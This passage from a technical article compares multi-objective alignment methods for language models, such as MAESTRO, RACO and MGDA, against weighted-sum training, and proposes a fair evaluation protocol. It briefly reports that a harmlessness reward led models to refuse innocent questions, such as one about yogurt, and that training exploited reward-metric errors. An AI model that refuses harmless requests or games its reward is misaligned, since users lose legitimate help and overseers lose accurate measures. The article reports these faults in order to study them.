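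The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails. Bone Soups is a variant of rewarded soups that trains each model on a skewed mixture of objectives, and Panacea trains one model on a fixed distribution of weights. The "lowest score" columns give each method's lowest weighted score across the sets of weights.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Lowest score, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | Lowest score, humour–helpful | GPU hours, harmless–helpful |
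|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 | at least 18.8 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 | 9.0 |

Eleven separate runs took 102 GPU hours. On summaries, where the two rewards were nearly independent, MAESTRO had no clear advantage. Its hypervolume matched that of Bone Soups, and its lowest score was worse.

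These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the adaptive distribution, because the methods differ in other ways. A separate test on Anthropic's dialogues isolated it by training the same model with three fixed distributions. The adaptive distribution gave a modest improvement for harmlessness and helpfulness, and a larger improvement for humour and helpfulness. The best fixed distribution differs between pairs of objectives, so with MAESTRO the developer doesn't have to tune it for each task. However, this result comes from PPO and may not carry over to DPO.

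A low weighted score may already be the best achievable at those weights, in which case more training won't raise it. In the original three-answer example, the highest possible weighted reward is 1 when all the weight is on one objective, but only 0.5 when the weights are equal. MAESTRO's rule would favour balanced weights in that example even if the model were already optimal at every weighting. Measuring the distance from the best achievable score would avoid this, but estimating that score would take extra training runs.

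Lee and colleagues also rescored the answers with reward models that none of the methods had used in training. MAESTRO kept its lead, but the test exposed a fault in the original harmlessness reward for Anthropic's dialogues. This reward gave high scores to models that, at high harmlessness weights, refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt.

### Two meanings of "joint"

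COS-DPO, MO-ODPO and MAESTRO train on many trade-offs jointly, but each uses a weighted sum for a given set of weights. COS-DPO weights the losses, MO-ODPO labels pairs by each response's weighted total score, and MAESTRO weights the rewards. All three therefore share the problems of weighted sums, including sensitivity to the rewards' scales. Gupta and colleagues rescale the rewards first to address this sensitivity.

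MGDA and RACO are joint in a different sense, because they choose each update by its effect on every objective, but each run produces a model for only one trade-off. A developer could combine the two ideas by drawing new weights at each step and applying RACO's correction to the weighted gradient. COS-DPO, MO-ODPO and MAESTRO don't do this, so their results are not evidence for or against combining gradients.

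### Choosing a method

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| A few known trade-offs | Train a separate model for each |
| One trade-off, but the weights are unknown | Train one model per objective, try weights by combining outputs, then train a final model |
| Many users, two or three objectives, ample computing power for serving | Combine outputs for each user |
| A few preset trade-offs, little computing power for training | Average parameters in advance and test each average |
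| Many users or many objectives, limited computing power for serving | Train one model that takes the weights as an input |

Adding objectives also requires more labels, so it can help to choose which labels to collect. With 1,800 labels on PKU-SafeRLHF, the selection method in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on its weaker objective to 6.74, compared with 5.43 for random selection. The gains were much smaller on datasets with four or five objectives.

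Whichever method a developer chooses, evenly spaced weights can give unevenly spaced results, so the developer should score a range of weights on held-out prompts before offering them to users. If the scores barely change, the weights have little effect on the model's responses. A public service also needs a minimum harmlessness weight enforced outside the prompt, because users who can write weights into the prompt could otherwise set harmlessness to zero.

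## Comparing the two approaches fairly

A joint method can outscore a weighted sum for reasons unrelated to how it combines the objectives. The model it trains may have moved further from the base model, or its developers may have tuned the method more carefully. A fair test keeps these and other factors equal so that only the method differs.

| What to match | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Data | If one method trains without the opposed pairs, the test measures the effect of filtering. |
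| Base model | A weak starting model leaves more room for improvement, so gains from different starting models are not comparable. |
| KL divergence reached | A method that moves further can gain more on one objective and lose more on another. |
| Tuning effort | The best of 20 trials usually beats the best of three, even for the same method. |
| Number of weight settings | More settings give a method more chances to reach a good trade-off. |
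| Compute | If a joint run costs twice as much, the same budget pays for two weighted-sum runs. |

### Why equal β is not enough

Two methods with the same β can end at very different distances from the base model. For the earlier pair with preference probabilities of 0.95 and 0.20, equal weights give target margins of 0.78 under reward weighting and 0.30 under loss weighting. If β is 0.5 and the base model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, reaching these targets raises y_1's probability to 0.83 under reward weighting and 0.65 under loss weighting. The KL divergences from the base model are then 0.23 and 0.04 nats, so reward weighting moves the model about five times as far by this measure.

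For pairs with an infinite target margin, the distance depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and joint methods also change the size of the steps. In the earlier two-parameter example, the step length was 0.73 under loss weighting, 0.55 under MGDA and 1.08 under RACO with c = 0.8. The Adam optimiser cancels a constant difference in length, but not one that varies during training.

Comparing checkpoints at the same measured KL divergence from the base model controls for how far each run has moved. Suppose a joint run ends at 12 nats with a harmlessness score of 0.80, and a weighted-sum run ends at 6 nats with 0.76. If the joint run scored only 0.75 when it passed 6 nats, its higher final score came from moving further, and longer training might bring the weighted-sum run to the same score.

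### The dispute in multi-task learning

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, argued over the same question in 2022 and 2023. Many papers had reported that specialised optimisers such as MGDA beat a weighted sum of the task losses. Two studies from 2022 found that the advantage disappeared once the weighted sum was properly tuned.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) kept the weights equal, tuned only standard safeguards against overfitting, such as penalising large parameters and stopping early, and gave the specialised optimisers the same kind of tuning. The table shows results on CelebA, a set of 200,000 face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes to predict. Of the specialised optimisers, PCGrad removes the conflicting part of each gradient, GradDrop randomly masks gradient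 entries whose signs conflict, and IMTL aims for a step equally aligned with every task's gradient.

| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 90.90 | 287 |
| MGDA | 90.22 | about 700 |
| IMTL | 90.93 | 361 |
| PCGrad | 90.93 | about 10,150 |
| GradDrop | 90.98 | 300 |
| Random weights at each step | 90.99 | 305 |

Each accuracy is an average of three runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 points or less on either side, which is narrow enough to rule out a large advantage for any of these optimisers on CelebA. Drawing new weights at random did as well as analysing the gradients. Results were similar on two other image datasets and in reinforcement learning with a simulated robot arm. With 50 robot tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher than that of equal weights, but the difference was not significant, and each PCGrad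 run took more than a week instead of 15 hours.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that specialised optimisers work partly by fitting the training data less closely, which delays overfitting. Similarly, RACO looked more balanced in the two-prompt DPO example only because it converged more slowly.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tuned the weights instead. They trained small models that each translated English into two languages, using nine mixtures of the languages and six learning rates, for 54 models per language pair. For French with Chinese and French with German, MGDA, PCGrad and the other specialised optimisers only reached points on the front that the weighted sums had also reached. The task weights in these optimisers barely changed during most runs, so they were effectively fixed.

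French with Romanian was different because it had only 610,000 Romanian training examples, compared with 41 million for French. A mixture of about 30% to 70% gave the best test results on both languages. The specialised optimisers stayed close to equal weights and did significantly worse.

The specialised optimisers were also slower. Training ran at 11.5 steps per second with a weighted sum and 4.8 with MGDA. A weighted-sum model with four times as many layers still ran at 5.5 steps per second, and it did better on both languages. A developer with compute to spare might therefore gain more from a larger model than from a joint method.

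The design gave the weighted sum an advantage, though, because its front came from 54 runs, while an optimiser with no settings of its own, such as MGDA, had six. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their search over weights took a great deal of computation. A developer who can do only a few runs might still prefer a method that finds a reasonable balance by itself.

### The reply on limited-capacity networks

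*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) showed that weighted sums can miss part of the Pareto front when a network is too small for its tasks. It studied linear networks that compress each input into q numbers and use them to make a separate prediction for each of k tasks. If q is at least k, every task can reach its lowest loss at once, and any positive weights achieve this. If q is smaller, the tasks compete for capacity.

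They analysed the two extremes, q = 1 and q = k − 1. For q = 1, weighted sums reach the whole front if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. If the signs can't be flipped this way, weighted sums miss part of the front under mild assumptions. With two tasks this is always possible, because flipping one sign turns a negative correlation into a positive one. With more tasks it soon becomes unlikely. If each correlation were independently as likely to be negative as positive, the chance would be 1 in 2 for three tasks, 1 in 8 for four and 1 in 64 for five.

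They tested this on three of the seven torques in a robot-arm dataset, with q = 1. They fitted 100,000 weighted-sum models with random weights, and most predicted one or two torques well and the rest poorly. MGDA and a faster variant of it found balanced solutions that none of these models had reached. In theory, choosing at random between two trained networks also closes the gap, for the same reason that randomised policies do.

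These results don't contradict the earlier experiments, and Hu and colleagues say they don't aim to refute them. They argue that the theory behind weighted sums assumes convexity, so it can't explain why weighted sums did so well on real neural networks. Their own theory covers only linear networks whose tasks share the same inputs. Fine-tuning all of a language model's parameters for two objectives is probably far from this setting, while training a small set of added parameters for five objectives may be closer.

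The language-model results described earlier are mixed. RACO mostly beat loss weighting, while MGDA-Decoupled's lead over equal weights was small enough to be noise. In Lu and Jiang's tests of nine algorithms, linear weighting was the only one to show interference on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but gradient methods also showed it on the Qwen2.5 models.

### Hypervolume and the worst objective

Researchers often summarise a set of models by its hypervolume. With two objectives, they plot each model's scores and pick a reference point that is worse than all of them. Each model defines a rectangle with one corner at the reference point and the opposite corner at its scores. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting any overlap once.

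The table gives invented scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The base model scores 0.5 on both.

| Method | Scores of its two models | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from the base model | Best "lowest score" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (0.90, 0.40) and (0.40, 0.90) | 0.56 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Joint | (0.65, 0.60) and (0.60, 0.65) | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

With (0, 0) as the reference point, each weighted-sum model covers an area of 0.36 and the two areas overlap by 0.16, so the hypervolume is 0.36 + 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.56. This is higher than the joint method's hypervolume, although both weighted-sum models are worse than the base model on one objective. The joint method has the higher minimum score, and it also has the higher hypervolume if the reference point is the base model. A published hypervolume is therefore hard to interpret without the reference point and the base model's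 hypervolume, which is 0.25 from (0, 0).

Adding a model also tends to raise hypervolume and can never lower it. If a third weighted-sum run scored 0.62 on both objectives, that method's hypervolume from (0, 0) would rise to 0.61 and the best of its models' lowest scores would rise to 0.62, putting it ahead of the joint method.

Averages across objectives have a similar weakness, because the choice of weights can change which method ranks higher. In the French and Chinese experiment, MGDA ranked above PCGrad when French had 90% of the weight in the evaluation, and below it when the two languages had equal weight.

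### Changes from the base model and variation between runs

Showing each objective's change from the base model prevents some misreadings. In the UltraFeedback tests by Vári-Kakas and colleagues, Gemma's wins minus losses on truthfulness came to 11.3 percentage points before training and 11.1 after training with summed-score labelling. A reader who saw only the second figure could mistake it for an improvement.

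Measuring small changes also requires several runs with different random seeds. Suppose the scores of runs that differ only in seed have a standard deviation of 1 point. With three seeds per method, the averages must differ by about 2.3 points before the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. With five seeds, 1.5 points is enough.

Repeating a run with different seeds doesn't measure the variation due to tuning. Xin and colleagues simulated developers who each try a grid of three learning rates, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, or 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2. The standard deviation of the best result across grids was six to seven times that across seeds. A result can therefore hold up across seeds and still come from a lucky choice of grid.

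This may explain some of the disagreement in the literature. Published error rates for MGDA on CelebA ranged from 8.25% to 10.82%, while MGDA and the weighted sum differed by only 0.3 points in Xin and colleagues' tests. Some papers may also have reported scores on the data they used to choose the model. The weighted sum's error was 8.73% on such data and 9.23% on the test set, and this 0.5-point gap is larger than the gap between the two methods.

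### Limits of common measurements

Preference margins on held-out pairs take little compute and need no judge. The measure Chen and colleagues used in RACO's summary experiments is close to the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, because a log-probability gap of 5 nats scores 0.993 and gaps between whole summaries are often larger. The measure also leaves out the base model. Shorter answers usually have higher total log-probabilities, so the base model may score well on conciseness before training, and only the change during training is informative. More importantly, margins are measured on answers the model didn't write, and a model can rank a pair correctly but write something quite different itself.

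The reward models used in training can score new answers, but training may have exploited their errors, as it did with the readability metric in the translation experiments. Their scores also favour reward weighting, which optimises them directly. A separate reward model trained on different data is a fairer test.

Language-model judges can assess new answers without sharing the training rewards' errors, but their instructions may give some objectives more weight than others, as in RACO's safety tests, which prioritise harmlessness. Asking about each objective separately avoids this. Judges may also be biased towards longer answers or the answer shown first, so it helps to run every comparison in both orders and record the answers' lengths.

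Ties can also hide differences. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that about 47% of Gemma's honesty comparisons were ties, compared with 6% for helpfulness. They suggest this is because honesty is close to a yes-or-no property and many creative prompts contain no factual claims to check. Such prompts leave less room for a measurable improvement in honesty.

All three measurements can miss rare harms. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 0.5% of prompts, a test with 400 prompts has a 13% chance of producing no dangerous answers. A harmlessness test should therefore include many risky prompts and count serious failures alongside the average.

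### A minimal protocol

The following test suits two objectives and a joint method that accepts weights, such as RACO.

1. **Baselines.** Include the untrained base model, loss weighting, and loss weighting with new random weights at each step. If the joint method can't beat random weights, its gradient calculations probably aren't helping. Add reward weighting if reward models are available, with the rewards standardised. Without that step, a weighted score can lose because of its scales, which may have happened in the protein-design test.
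2. **Tuning.** Give every method 12 trials, for example four learning rates at each of three weights. A method with an extra setting, such as RACO's c, has to search it within the same 12. If the best value is at the edge of the range, extend the range for every method. Choose settings on validation prompts and keep the test prompts for the end.
3. **Main runs.** Train at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, with five seeds each. With tuning, that makes 37 runs per method. If joint runs cost more, spend the difference on extra weights for the weighted sum.
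4. **Measurements.** Pick a KL divergence that every method reaches, and compare checkpoints there. On at least 1,000 new prompts, score each objective with a judge or reward model that played no part in training. Report changes from the base model, serious failures, answer length and GPU hours.

Researchers should fix the rule for declaring a winner before the main runs. Comparing the methods only at equal weights can mislead, because a joint run at 0.8 may reach the same trade-off as a weighted-sum run at 0.6. Comparing the whole set of models from each method is better. Each setting's scores are averaged over its seeds, and one setting covers another if it is no more than 0.02 worse on any objective, on a scale from 0 to 1. One method covers the other if, for each of the other's settings, it has at least one setting that covers it.

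| Joint method covers the weighted sum | Weighted sum covers the joint method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The joint method wins |
| No | Yes | The weighted sum wins |
| Yes | Yes | No meaningful difference, so use the cheaper method |
| No | No | Neither wins, because each reaches a trade-off that the other doesn't |

These outcomes match the four answers that Drago and colleagues let annotators give when comparing two options, with "equally good" and "incomparable" as separate answers. The invented models in the hypervolume example are incomparable under this rule.

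Two checks should come before the verdict. The first is to train another weighted-sum model in any gap between two weighted-sum models where the joint method has an uncovered setting, and to allow the joint method the same number of extra runs. The second is to resample the seeds and prompts 1,000 times and apply the rule to each resample. A method should be declared the winner only if it wins in at least 95% of the resamples. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. With five seeds this is only a rough check, so a narrow win should be tested again on another base model.
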